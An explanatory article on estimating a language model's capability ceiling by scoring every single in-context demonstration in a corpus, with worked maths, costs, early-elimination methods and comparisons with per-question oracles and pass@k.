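# Exhaustive Search over Single In-Context Examples as an Estimate of a Language Model's Ceiling

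## What the search is meant to measure

Exhaustive search over single in-context examples estimates how well a language model can do a task when the evaluator may change only the text before each question. The evaluator takes a fixed collection of worked examples, puts the same example before every test question, records the model's average score, and repeats this for each example. The highest average score is used as an approximate ceiling on how well the model can do with this kind of prompting.

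The choice of example can greatly affect a model's output. *In-context Examples Selection for Machine Translation* (Agrawal, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) tested how well XGLM, a multilingual language model, translated news sentences between English and German and between English and Russian when each sentence was preceded by one sample translation. Across 100 different samples, with the model and test sentences unchanged, quality varied by up to 20 points on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation's wording matches a human one. With a single well-chosen sample, the same model scored between about 23 and 32 on news text, so a 20-point difference can separate a usable translation from a very poor one.

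### Prompts, demonstrations and weights

A prompt is the whole text that a language model receives before it produces its answer. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) divides a prompt into a format, a set of examples and an order for those examples. The format, or template, is a pattern with blanks for the examples and the question. The paper's sample prompt for sorting film reviews labels "Subpar acting" Negative and "Beautiful film" Positive, then gives "Amazing" without a label for the model to fill in. Each labelled review is a demonstration, a worked example that shows an input and its desired output before the question.

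This prompt is two-shot because it contains two demonstrations. A few-shot prompt contains several, a one-shot prompt contains one, and a zero-shot prompt contains none, leaving the model with only the question and perhaps an instruction. Using a single demonstration removes a large source of variation, which is the order of the demonstrations. Zhao and colleagues raised the accuracy of a small version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, from 54.3% to 93.4% by changing only the order of four demonstrations.

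Researchers call a model's use of the demonstrations in its prompt in-context learning. "Learning" is a loose word here, because the model's weights, the numbers that are set in training and determine how it continues a text, do not change. *In-Context Demonstration Selection with Cross Entropy Difference* (Iter, Pryzant and colleagues, 2023) defines in-context learning as the setting in which the weights are frozen and the only remaining way to improve the model's predictions is to choose the context. Fine-tuning changes the weights by continuing the training on examples of the task, so it affects every later use of the model, while a demonstration has an effect only when it is in the prompt.

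A demonstration does not always help. On DBPedia, a test that asks which of fourteen topics a text belongs to, Zhao and colleagues saw mean accuracy fall from 36.0% with no demonstration to 25.9% with one. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples*, tested eight models of up to 13 billion parameters and found that one example could markedly raise or lower accuracy, depending on the example. Much of the evidence comes from models of about this size, which are small by current standards. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026) found that the choice of examples still mattered for a much larger model, Qwen-235B. With the template, the questions and the number of demonstrations held constant, examples that made the intended task clear consistently worked better than ambiguous ones.

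### Performance and capability

A model's score on a test measures its performance, meaning what it did on those questions under one prompt. Capability is broader and includes whatever some prompt or other method could get the model to do. Elicitation is any effort to make a model show an ability it has, by prompting, training or other means. A latent capability is an ability that a model has but does not show under ordinary prompting. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* describes such abilities as dormant until fine-tuning or prompt design brings them out.

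A low score may therefore mean that the model lacks the ability, or only that the prompt failed to bring it out. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) shows how one demonstration can help distinguish the two. It compares a model with a pruned version, made smaller by deleting half of the weights. Without a demonstration, the pruned model's accuracy was 23.5 percentage points below the original's on Swahili questions and 12.5 points below on Arabic ones. With one demonstration, the gaps shrank to 5.5 points and 1.0 point. Each demonstration was simply the first item in its language outside the test questions, not one picked for quality. Most of the apparent damage in those two languages thus lay in how the pruned model handled a question without a demonstration. In Bengali, the gap narrowed only from 10.0 to 7.5 points. A single arbitrary example cannot show whether pruning destroyed something there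 or a different example would have closed the gap.

When the questions call for facts, a demonstration probably draws out what the model already knows rather than teaching it the task. In *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2024), one demonstration raised accuracy on a knowledge task from 0 to 70%, and further demonstrations added little. A single worked example can hardly contain the answers to all the other questions, so the model must have had most of them already. The same paper's categorisation task gives more reason to think that demonstrations teach the task. Accuracy passed 80% only with more than seven demonstrations, which looks more like working out a rule from evidence in the prompt.

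Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, looked inside the model for the latent part of an ability. Their prompts describe a hidden grid whose points are named after fruit. The model reads the names along a long walk between neighbouring points, and must then name the fruit two steps to the right of a given fruit. Accuracy rose when the prompt began with solved grids in which the fruit was arranged differently. The researchers then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read information off a model's internal activity, to recover which fruits were neighbours. The probes did about as well with no solved grids in the prompt as with thirty-two, so the model had built a map of the grid either way, and the demonstrations affected whether it used the map. Erasing the map from the internal activity also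 did more harm, relative to erasing something random, when solved grids preceded the question. This is unusually direct evidence, though the map is only part of the ability, since the model must also use it.

### A ceiling and a floor

The collection of demonstrations that the search tries is the candidate corpus, and the questions on which it scores each of them are the evaluation set. Write *s*(*d*) for the average score on the evaluation set when demonstration *d* comes before every question. The best-single-example score is then

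*M* = the maximum of *s*(*d*) over all *d* in the corpus.

Therefore *s*(*d*) ≤ *M* for every demonstration *d* in the corpus. Let *C* be the highest average score that the model could reach on the same questions by any method of elicitation. Then *M* ≤ *C*, because showing the model the highest-scoring demonstration is one such method.

To see how the two readings differ, suppose a model gets 40% of the evaluation set right zero-shot, 52% with a typical demonstration from the corpus, 66% with the best one, and 80% after fine-tuning.

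The evaluator can say that no demonstration in this corpus, used alone and in this template for all the questions, does better than 66% on this evaluation set. That is the ceiling, and every qualification in the sentence is needed. An example from elsewhere might do better, as might two examples together, a reworded instruction, or a different example for each question. The evaluator can also say that the model is capable of at least 66% on these questions, since it has just scored 66%. That is the floor, and the fine-tuned score suggests how far above it the model's capability may lie. (On fresh questions the winning example will usually do somewhat worse, because the best of many noisy scores owes part of its lead to luck.)

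The typical example recovers 12 of the 40 points between the zero-shot and fine-tuned scores, and the best example recovers 26. The remaining 14 are harder to interpret, because fine-tuning may have elicited an ability that no single example in the corpus could elicit, or it may have taught the model a new one.

The ceiling found with single examples can be well below the limit of a model's capability. In *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026) tested small models on MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With one demonstration, and with as many as five, Phi-4-mini's answers collapsed into a single category. With fifteen, it reached 81% accuracy. The researchers drew their examples from ten random sets and did not search a whole corpus, so a better single example may exist. But the best score among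 their one-example prompts would have greatly underestimated even what Phi-4-mini could do through prompting alone.

Adding more examples of the same kind to the corpus may do little to raise the ceiling, at least in translation. When Agrawal and colleagues enlarged their pool from 100 candidates to 1,000, the highest BLEU score rose by only 0.5 points.

### Why evaluators want such a number

A model's score with a single in-context example depends on the example as well as the model. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) tested five single-example prompts on the same frozen video question-answering system. Accuracy on the same questions ranged from 53.06% to 71.20%, compared with about 55% when no example was given. Depending on the prompt, an evaluator could have reported a gain of 16 points or a loss of 2. The average gain was 5.88 points, too little to distinguish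 from chance with only five prompts. Some of the spread probably comes from the grading. A second language model graded the answers with the same example in view, and examples that showed an answer being accepted seem to have made it more lenient.

Ahmad and colleagues recommend averaging over several draws, which gives the typical score, 52% in the invented case. The maximum over a fixed corpus instead measures how well the model can do with one example from that corpus, and the evaluator doesn't have to choose the example. Two evaluators who use the same corpus, template and evaluation set should get the same number, or nearly the same if the model's answers vary between runs, regardless of their skill at writing prompts.

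The best example can score much higher than one chosen unluckily or without skill. Agrawal and colleagues picked their best example on one set of sentences and tested it on another. For translation into English, that one example slightly outscored sixteen random ones, by 32.16 to 31.26 BLEU from German and by 30.48 to 30.38 from Russian. It scored slightly lower than the random ones for translation out of English. They warn that testing with random examples can underestimate how well prompting can work, which is the more worrying error for anyone who wants to know whether a model could do something dangerous.

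A maximum also gives people who design methods for choosing examples a target. Iter and colleagues used 256 candidate demonstrations and eight datasets. On a small fine-tuned model, random choice averaged 0.46 across the datasets and their own selection method averaged 0.50. Choosing the best candidate for each question, with knowledge of the answers, gave 0.80. Iter and colleagues interpret the gap between 0.50 and 0.80 as room for improvement, but they concede that there may be no way to predict which examples will be exceptional. If there is no way, a method that has to choose without the answers cannot fully reach the target.

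The practice has no settled name, and it is not an established way of measuring capability. Iter and colleagues call their version an "oracle" and its result a "true upper bound". *ClusterFewshot* (Bar Haim, Katz and Wolf, 2026) uses "one-shot scoring" for trying every candidate as the sole demonstration on a small set of questions, but only to assemble the high scorers into a few-shot prompt. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same phrase for rating training data once, before training begins. Agrawal and colleagues speak of a "task-level" prompt, while *How Many Demonstrations Do You Need for In-context Learning?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) calls any example that leads to the right answer on a given question a "positive demo". The searches also have different aims. Agrawal and colleagues wanted one example that serves for every sentence, whereas Iter and colleagues,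 like Chen and colleagues, allowed each question its own. Choosing an example for each question can never give a lower score than using one example for all of them, and it usually gives a higher one.

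## How the search is run and what it costs

Let *N* be the number of demonstrations in the candidate corpus and *Q* the number of questions in the evaluation set. The steps of the search are:

1. Fix the template, the decoding settings (which control how the model picks its next word) and the rule for scoring an answer.
2. Remove every candidate that also appears among the evaluation questions, including near-copies.
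3. Add the empty prompt, with no demonstration at all, as one more candidate.
4. Put one candidate *d* alone before each of the *Q* questions and score each answer: 1 if it is right, 0 if it is wrong, or a grade in between if the task allows partial credit.
5. Average those scores to get *s*(*d*), then move on to the next candidate.
6. Keep all *N* + 1 averages, and report the largest as the best-single-example score.

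### Details to settle before the search

The scoring rule can affect a demonstration's *s*(*d*), and therefore which example wins. Dikaios and colleagues used the same wording for every model, with the worked example first and the new question last. Instead of letting the model write freely, they added up the log-probabilities of the tokens (word pieces) in each permitted label and took the label with the highest total. This makes the result repeatable and leaves no badly formatted answers to interpret. But each extra token can only lower the total, so a longer label such as "Not Entailment" tends to start at a disadvantage against "Entailment". They also rescaled the totals to sum to one, which does not change which label scores highest.

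When a task requires the model to write out its reasoning, the evaluator usually has to let it generate text, and the answers may vary between runs. The evaluator can ask each question several times and average the results, but this multiplies the computation required.

Removing overlaps matters because if a candidate example is also a test question, the prompt contains the answer. Dikaios and colleagues removed 150 examples from the dataset to use in their prompts and tested every prompt on the rest. *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (2024) had too little data for that. It covers five systems, each with an assurance case, which is a structured argument that the system is safe. Each system served in turn as the only example, and the other four served as the test. This is a very small exhaustive search, but its candidates faced different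 questions. When a system that is hard to write about is the example, it is left out of the test, so that candidate gets an easier test than the others. One system was the best example when ties were included and another when they were left out, so the evaluator should also choose a tie rule in advance.

Keeping every example's score shows whether the best one is far ahead or a hundred others do nearly as well, and can show what the high scorers have in common. When Dikaios and colleagues grouped their one-example results by the example's label, entailment examples did best in most cases for four of their five models. On MNLI, a three-way inference test, an entailment example led Llama 3.1 to use the three labels in almost exactly the right proportions. After a neutral example, about 30% of its answers would have had to change label to match the true proportions. A corpus with few entailment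 examples could therefore give this model a lower ceiling for a reason that has little to do with its inference ability.

### Why the empty prompt belongs in the corpus

Without the empty prompt among the candidates, the highest score in the search could be lower than the model's score with no example. This is a real risk for models trained to reason at length. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested five such models of up to 32 billion parameters. They placed a similar problem before each question, with a full solution written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. Adding one such example cut accuracy by roughly 6 to 16% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and by 1 to 5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The models often treated the new problem as if it were the example and copied steps that did not apply. Wang and colleagues chose a different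 example for each question by similarity and did not search for the best one, so some example in their collection of 114,000 may still have helped. If every example lowers the score, the empty prompt scores highest, and the evaluator learns that no example in the corpus improves on zero-shot prompting.

*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports a similar choice for a base model, a model not yet trained to follow instructions. The developers used demonstrations for standard reasoning tests but dropped them on harder problems, where an example can limit how long the model reasons. Longer worked solutions generally raised scores on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, so a corpus for reasoning tasks should include solutions of different lengths. For the standard tests, the developers selected demonstrations that gave strong results across several models. This suits a comparison between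 models, but it does not find any one model's ceiling, since each model may have a different best example.

An evaluator cannot remove the harmful candidates just by checking them for mistakes. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) took prompts containing 32 labelled film reviews and replaced some of the reviews with reworded ones whose labels were still correct, such as a negative review that puts "I can't say" before praise for the film. Accuracy on ordinary reviews fell, in some cases below the zero-shot level. They suggest that the model learned the reversal of meaning as part of the task. Their prompts contained many examples, but the results suggest that an evaluator can be sure whether a correct example helps only by running it.

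### Why exhaustive search stops at one example

With 1,000 candidates and 200 questions, the search takes 1,000 × 200 = 200,000 calls to the model, and the empty prompt adds another 200. No call depends on the result of another, so they can all run in parallel.

The search can also avoid some repeated processing. Purohit, V and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Efficient Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning*, point out that a fixed set of examples allows prompt caching, which stores the model's processing of the start of a prompt and reuses it. In an exhaustive search, each demonstration comes before 200 different questions. If a demonstration is 300 tokens long and a question is 100, the model processes 80 million tokens without caching and about 20 million with it.

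Searching over more than one example takes many more model calls. The order of examples affects the result, so the evaluator has to try every ordering of every set. The table shows the number of calls for the same corpus and questions, and the time they would take at 1,000 calls a second.

| Examples in the prompt | Different prompts | Calls to the model | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 200,000 | 3 minutes |
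| 2 | 999,000 | about 200 million | 2.3 days |
| 3 | about 1 billion | about 200 billion | 6 years |
| 4 | about 1 trillion | about 200 trillion | 6,300 years |

A well-funded laboratory could search all pairs of examples but not all sets of four, which is the practical reason to stop at one example. The drawback is that several examples often work better than one. In eleven of Dikaios and colleagues' fifteen combinations of model and dataset, the best average result came from a prompt with more than one example. Llama 3.1, by contrast, did best with a single entailment example on all three datasets.

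With a very small corpus, it is possible to try everything. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness-guided Few-shot Prompting for Large Language Models*, give the number of prompts that *N* candidates can form, in any number and order:

the sum, for *k* from 1 to *N*, of *N*!/(*N* − *k*)!

Four candidate examples give 64 possible prompts, and eight give 109,600. Ma and colleagues' figure for eight, more than a million, is too high. They tried all 64 prompts from sets of four on several datasets and models. For BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, one dataset needed more than 120 hours of processing on A100 chips, then among the fastest available.

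Ma and colleagues found that accuracy varied widely between prompts. On TREC, a dataset for classifying questions by the kind of answer they call for, BLOOM's accuracy averaged 47.9% across all 64 prompts. The prompt their method picked averaged 66.8%, so the best of the 64 was at least 18.9 points above the average. They also tested demonstrations one at a time to rule out the effect of order. They report that accuracy again varied highly with the choice of example, but they give no figures for the spread.

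### Scoring every example on a few questions

The other way to save calls is to ask fewer questions. Bar Haim and colleagues do this in the one-shot scoring step of ClusterFewshot.

The method first runs the model on the training examples, usually 100, and keeps those the model solves, along with the model's reasoning. It then clusters the validation questions, usually 250, by meaning and takes the three questions nearest the centre of each cluster. Each retained example's score is its *s*(*d*) computed on these questions alone. For GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, three clusters gave nine questions. Bar Haim and colleagues show 85 retained examples for this task, so the scoring takes 765 calls, compared with 21,250 on the full validation set.

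ClusterFewshot uses the scores to build two few-shot prompts, one with the highest-scoring examples overall and the other with the highest-scoring example from each cluster of training examples. It tests both on the full validation set and keeps the better one. Bar Haim and colleagues compared ClusterFewshot with random search over sets of demonstrations and with MIPROv2, which searches over instructions and demonstrations together. The results below are for Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over three runs. HotPotQA questions require facts from two Wikipedia passages, and the Iris task is to identify a flower's species from its measurements.

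| Method | GSM8K | HotPotQA | Iris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 82.8% | 30.6% | 42.7% |
| Random search | 85.6%, 23.6 min | 46.0%, 42.9 min | 78.0%, 1.5 min |
| MIPROv2 | 84.8%, 19.8 min | 44.9%, 59.1 min | 79.3%, 2.8 min |
| ClusterFewshot | 87.8%, 18.4 min | 46.3%, 25.5 min | 83.3%, 0.5 min |

ClusterFewshot's reduction in runtime is clearer than its gain in accuracy. On GSM8K, its worst run scored higher than the best run of random search. On HotPotQA, it led random search by 0.3 points, while its own runs differed by almost five points. With the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, random search was very slightly ahead on HotPotQA. The Iris test set has only 50 flowers, so each one changes the score by two points. ClusterFewshot also used somewhat more tokens than either other method on GSM8K, so its shorter runtime there did not come from processing less text.

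These results are weaker evidence of how well the one-example scores work. A score based on nine questions can take only ten values, about 11 percentage points apart. If the model answered 85% of questions correctly with any of the 85 candidates, each candidate would have a 23% chance of a perfect score, and about 20 would tie for first place by luck. The method would then have to choose at most four of them for the prompt.

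Tests by Bar Haim and colleagues suggest that the one-example scores add little on their own. On GSM8K, prompts built only from the highest-scoring examples reached 86.1%, and prompts built from examples at the centres of the clusters reached 86.4%. In the same comparison, the full method reached 88.1% by testing two finished prompts on the validation set and choosing between them. Using fifteen questions instead of nine to score each example did not improve the results on any of the three tasks, though a small benefit could be hard to see with three runs each.

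Some evidence also suggests that examples with high individual ratings do not always combine well. Schoch and Ji rated examples by the average accuracy of the prompts that contained them, across many orders and prompt lengths. They then built prompts for Llama 2 from the six highest-rated examples. With two or more examples in the prompt, randomly chosen examples did better, although their results were less stable. The ratings are not one-example scores, so this is only indirect evidence against ClusterFewshot's approach. It matters less to an evaluator who wants only the best single-example score, because that score comes from a prompt with one example.

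### Dropping weak candidates early

An exhaustive search uses as many calls on the worst example as on the best. Statisticians study how to avoid this in a problem called best-arm identification, named after slot machines, or one-armed bandits. A player with a limited number of pulls wants to find the machine with the highest average payout. Here each example is a machine, and testing it on one question is a pull. *Asymptotically Optimal Linear Best Feasible Arm Identification with Fixed Budget* (2025) describes two standard methods for a limited number of pulls. Successive rejects removes the weakest option after each round until one is left, while sequential halving removes the weaker half each round.

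An evaluator with 1,000 candidates could use a similar plan:

- Test all 1,000 on 10 questions, for 10,000 calls.
- Test the best 250 on 40 questions, for another 10,000.
- Test the best 50 on all 200 questions, for another 10,000.

The total is 30,000 calls instead of 200,000, or 25,500 if the evaluator keeps the earlier answers and asks only new questions at each stage.

The main risk is dropping the best example in the first round. In the earlier invented case, the best example gives 66% accuracy. If all the others give 52% and each answer is an independent draw, the best example has about a 41% chance of missing the top 250 after ten questions. Giving every candidate the same ten questions should reduce the risk somewhat, because differences in difficulty affect all the candidates alike. Starting with 40 questions would lower the chance to roughly one in eight, but that round alone would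 require 40,000 calls.

Losing the best example matters little if many others are nearly as good, but it matters a great deal if only that example brings out the ability, which is when an exhaustive search is most useful. The winner's score on all 200 questions is still a lower bound, but it may not be the highest score any example in the corpus could produce, because 950 of the candidates were not tested on the full set.

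The evaluator may still be able to make a weaker claim, that the winner's true average is probably within a certain margin of the best. The evaluator chooses the margin and a probability in advance, then designs the search so that the claim holds with at least that probability. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) traces this idea to Robert Bechhofer's work in 1954. Some later methods run the next trials on the current leader and its strongest rival, where the doubt is greatest.

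*Efficient Prompt Optimization Through the Lens of Best Arm Identification* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) applied these methods to prompts in a framework called TRIPLE. Most of the candidates were instructions, not demonstrations. With 30 candidates and 150 calls, sequential halving has five rounds of 30 calls, so it discards half of the prompts after one question each. Its chosen prompts still scored on average 15% higher, in relative terms, than those chosen by dividing the calls equally, on both GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. A related method that can drop a prompt after any call scored 12% higher on GPT-3.5 and 16% higher on Llama 2. The advantage shrank as the number of calls grew, and at 900 calls, or 30 per prompt, all the methods did about equally well. Early elimination therefore helps when calls are limited, but it does not find a higher ceiling than a full search would.

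Shi and colleagues also tried choosing sets of four demonstrations from 50 candidates with only 100 calls. Their better variant ranked 1.33 on average among four methods across twelve tasks, compared with 2.83 for dividing the calls equally and 3.75 for random choice.

Purohit and colleagues went further with CASE, which searches over sets of five examples. It keeps a list of the ten leading sets and five challengers, and tests one of these fifteen at a time. After each test it updates a simple formula that predicts a set's score from how similar its examples are to the validation questions, then uses the predictions to choose new challengers. Compared with EXPLORA, an earlier selection method, CASE cut the number of calls from 9,986 to 1,420 on TabMWP, a set of mathematics questions about tables, and from 3,619 to 480 on GSM8K. On AquaRat, another mathematics test, it needed slightly more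 calls than EXPLORA. Accuracy was similar or somewhat better on most tasks. EXPLORA is not an exhaustive search either, so the comparison does not show how close CASE came to the best possible set. A set that works well for reasons unrelated to similarity could have a low predicted score and never be tested.

Purohit and colleagues also tested each set in their pool once and chose the one with the highest score. This did worse than CASE on all five of their tasks, for example 76.7% against 79.9% on GSM8K. They attribute this to overfitting, because the chosen set suited the particular validation questions, of which they normally used only 20. Trying every candidate does not help much if there are too few validation questions to tell the candidates apart.

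Another way to save money is to search with a cheaper model. Purohit and colleagues chose the examples for their main GPT-3.5 results by running CASE on Mistral 7B, a much smaller model. Examples chosen with Llama 2 7B instead gave 77.8% on GSM8K, two points lower, but did better on AquaRat. An evaluator could use a small model to draw up a shortlist and then score the shortlist on the model of interest, but this could discard an example that helps only the larger model.

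The method from Ma and colleagues that requires the fewest model calls needs no evaluation questions. It places each demonstration before a meaningless input such as "[N/A]" and checks how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible labels. An uneven spread suggests that the demonstration biases the model towards one answer. Testing 1,000 candidates takes 1,000 calls. The method works only for tasks with a fixed set of labels, and its results were mixed. For BLOOM, a prompt made from the two examples that gave the most even spreads scored 55.4% on TREC, above the 47.9% average of all the prompts. On RTE, a test of whether one text follows from another, it scored 55.6%, below the 62.4% average.

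## One example for all questions or the best example for each

The search produces a table of scores with a row for each demonstration and a column for each question. "Oracle" and "upper bound" can refer to either of two numbers from that table. The best-single-example score is the highest row average. The per-question best score is the average of the highest entry in each column, so each question gets whichever demonstration works best for it.

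In this invented table, 1 is a right answer and 0 a wrong one.

| Demonstration | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 60% |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 60% |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 40% |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 40% |
| Best in column | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

A and B tie for the best-single-example score at 60%. The per-question best score is 100% because every question has at least one demonstration that works. C is one of the two worst demonstrations on average, so removing it wouldn't change the best-single-example score. But the model answers Q4 correctly only with C, so without C the per-question best score would fall to 80%.

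The first number can never exceed the second. Write *s*(*d*, *q*) for the score on question *q* with demonstration *d*. Then

*M* = the maximum over *d* of the average over *q* of *s*(*d*, *q*)

*P* = the average over *q* of the maximum over *d* of *s*(*d*, *q*)

A demonstration never scores higher on a question than the best demonstration for that question, so its average score over all the questions is at most *P*. This includes the demonstration that scores *M*, so *M* ≤ *P*. The two are equal only if a single demonstration is at least as good as all the others on every question.

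Someone without the answers can still use the winning demonstration for every question, but to reach *P* they would have to know which demonstration to use for each question. When a correct answer is easy to recognise, as with a program that can be tested, they can try every demonstration and keep the answer that works. A correct answer to a history question usually isn't easy to recognise, so *P*, unlike *M*, may not be a lower bound on what the model can do.

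Computer scientists who choose between programs for solving hard logic problems have separate names for the two cases. *ASlib* (2015), a benchmark library, calls the program with the best overall record the "single best solver". The "virtual best solver" is a hypothetical program that picks the best real one for each problem.

### A search over 256 examples

The 0.80 that Iter and colleagues reported in 2023 is the score when each question is given its best example. Their candidate corpus had 32 examples from each of eight question-answering datasets, and a question could use an example from any dataset. They used T-Few, a 3-billion-parameter model.

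The reported zero-shot average of 0.27 is for the model before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on the 256 examples, the model averaged 0.49 with no demonstration, so much of the apparent rise from 0.27 to 0.80 came from training.

The gain varied greatly between datasets. The scores below, all for the fine-tuned model, are accuracies for the first four datasets and measures of overlap with a reference answer for the rest.

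| Dataset | Kind of answer | No example | Random example | Best for each question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Yes or no | 0.629 | 0.481 | 0.969 |
| NP-BoolQ | Yes or no | 0.574 | 0.574 | 1.000 |
| RACE | Multiple choice | 0.552 | 0.585 | 0.813 |
| OpenBookQA | Multiple choice | 0.576 | 0.432 | 0.906 |
| SQuAD2 | Words from a passage | 0.368 | 0.322 | 0.784 |
| NewsQA | Words from a passage | 0.509 | 0.490 | 0.794 |
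| NarrativeQA | Free wording | 0.347 | 0.480 | 0.650 |
| NaturalQA | Free wording | 0.376 | 0.326 | 0.454 |

The gains over a random example were above 0.4 on both yes/no datasets and smallest, at 0.17 and 0.13, on the two datasets whose answers can be worded freely, as would be expected if lucky guesses account for part of the 0.80. They probably don't account for all of it, since SQuAD2 also gained 0.46 and its answers are harder to guess.

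The best-for-each accuracies are all multiples of 1/32, which suggests that the search used only 32 questions per dataset. Most of the other accuracies are not, so the columns may not cover exactly the same questions.

Iter and colleagues also checked which datasets the best examples came from. At least one example from a different dataset did as well as the best of all 256 for 98% of questions, compared with 91% for examples from the question's own dataset. They conclude that examples from other datasets can be highly effective.

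This does not show that such examples are better, or even as good, because each question had 224 candidates from other datasets and only 32 from its own, and a tie counted for both groups. If all questions were equally hard and each example succeeded or failed independently, 91% from 32 tries would imply that each example works roughly 7% of the time, while 98% from 224 tries would imply less than about 2%. A fairer comparison would draw 32 examples at random from the other datasets.

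### How guesses raise the score

If each of *N* prompts independently has a probability *p* of producing the right answer to a question, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

A model that answers yes/no questions by tossing a coin has *p* = 0.5. With five prompts, its expected per-question best score is already 96.9%, the same as the BoolQ result. With 256 prompts, it is almost exactly 100%. Even a model that answers correctly only 1% of the time would have a 92% chance of getting a question right under at least one of 256 prompts.

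In practice the answers are not independent, because a model that assigns high probability to a wrong answer may give it under every prompt. But guessing can inflate the score even without randomness. Suppose one demonstration makes the model answer "yes" to every yes/no question and another makes it answer "no". One of the two is always right, so the per-question best score is 100%, even though the model's answers don't depend on the question. If "yes" is correct for half of the questions, the best-single-example score is 50%.

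Real demonstrations can have a weaker version of this effect. For example, Dikaios and colleagues found that the label of a single example changed how often Llama 3.1 used each label in its answers.

The score of 1.000 on NP-BoolQ could therefore come from knowledge, guessing or both. A failure is more informative. If BoolQ did have 32 questions, the model got one of them wrong under all 256 prompts, which suggests a firmly held mistake or an error in the answer key.

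### Questions solved alone, with help or not at all

One way to limit lucky guesses is to give the model a single attempt with a carefully built prompt, instead of counting a success under any of hundreds of prompts. Cui and Sachan (2025), in *Investigating the Zone of Proximal Development of Language Models for In-Context Learning*, did this with eight Llama models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. The psychologist Lev Vygotsky used "zone of proximal development" for the problems that a learner can solve with help but not alone. Cui and Sachan sorted questions into three groups: those the model solved without demonstrations, those it solved only with them, and those it did not solve either way.

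They could not find the best possible demonstrations for each question, so they built an approximation:

1. Collect examples that resemble the question and its answer, or the answer alone, by matching words and by matching meaning.
2. Add random examples from the less similar half of the collection, in case a dissimilar one helps.
3. Choose the example that makes the model give the highest probability to the true answer.
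4. Keep that example in the prompt and choose the next one in the same way, until there are eight.

Cui and Sachan describe the result as a lower bound on what ideal demonstrations could achieve, because better demonstrations may exist. But the method uses the true answer to build the prompt, so the result may not be a lower bound on what the model understands. In EZStance, one of their two datasets, the task is to decide whether a text is for, against or neutral towards something. A search for similar answers will tend to return examples with the correct label, and eight of those could push the model towards that label regardless of the text. This is less of a problem for the other dataset, GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems with worked solutions as answers.

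On GSM8K, these prompts made the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct model competitive with the two 70-billion-parameter models. A standard method that chooses similar examples without knowing the answer scored about 20 points lower on average across the models and both datasets. It also caused some models to fail questions they had solved alone, up to 14% of all questions on GSM8K and 18% on EZStance. Cui and Sachan kept these questions in the "solved alone" group, which has the same effect as letting each question use the empty prompt if that works best.

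To test whether success with demonstrations was predictable, they also trained a statistical model on the text of each question and which language model was answering, without showing it the demonstrations. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking, its predictions scored 0.82 on GSM8K and 0.66 on EZStance. Some of this predictability comes from easy questions that the models could solve anyway. Still, the GSM8K result would be hard to explain if success with demonstrations were mostly luck. Luck or the particular examples could matter more on EZStance.

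### Repeated attempts with the same prompt

Researchers also count a question as solved after one success when every try uses the same prompt. Pass@*k* is the share of questions that the model solves at least once in *k* samples from that prompt. The samples differ because the model picks each word partly at random.

To get a stable estimate, evaluators usually draw *n* samples, with *n* at least as large as *k*, and count the number *c* that are right. Write C(*a*, *b*) for the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The estimate for one question is

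1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

For example, suppose that 2 of 10 answers are right and *k* is 3. There are 120 ways to choose three answers, and 56 of those contain no right answer. The estimate is therefore 1 − 56/120, or 53%.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied what a model gains from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards answers a program can check. They used pass@*k* to measure the boundary of a model's reasoning ability, and compared models before and after this training. The starting models were base models, except for code and visual problems, where they had already been trained to follow instructions.

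The trained models did better with one try, but with tens or hundreds of tries the base models usually caught up and often overtook them. Yue and colleagues conclude that this training makes a model find right answers more often without giving it new ways to reason.

The table shows one of their comparisons, on competition mathematics problems from Omni-MATH. It also shows a similar test from *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), on 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition.

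| Source and model | 1 try | 256 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues: base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| Yue and colleagues: after 150 training steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| Yue and colleagues: after 450 training steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues: base model | 10.3% | 61.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues: trained model | 19.8% | 61.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues: mixture of the two | 19.0% | 67.5% |

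To guard against lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues included programming tasks, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests. They also read the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest mathematics problems that the models had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems. On AIME 2024, it had one for five of the six problems they could judge. These checks make guessing an unlikely explanation for most of the successes, but they require the model to write out its reasoning, so they can't be applied to a bare "yes".

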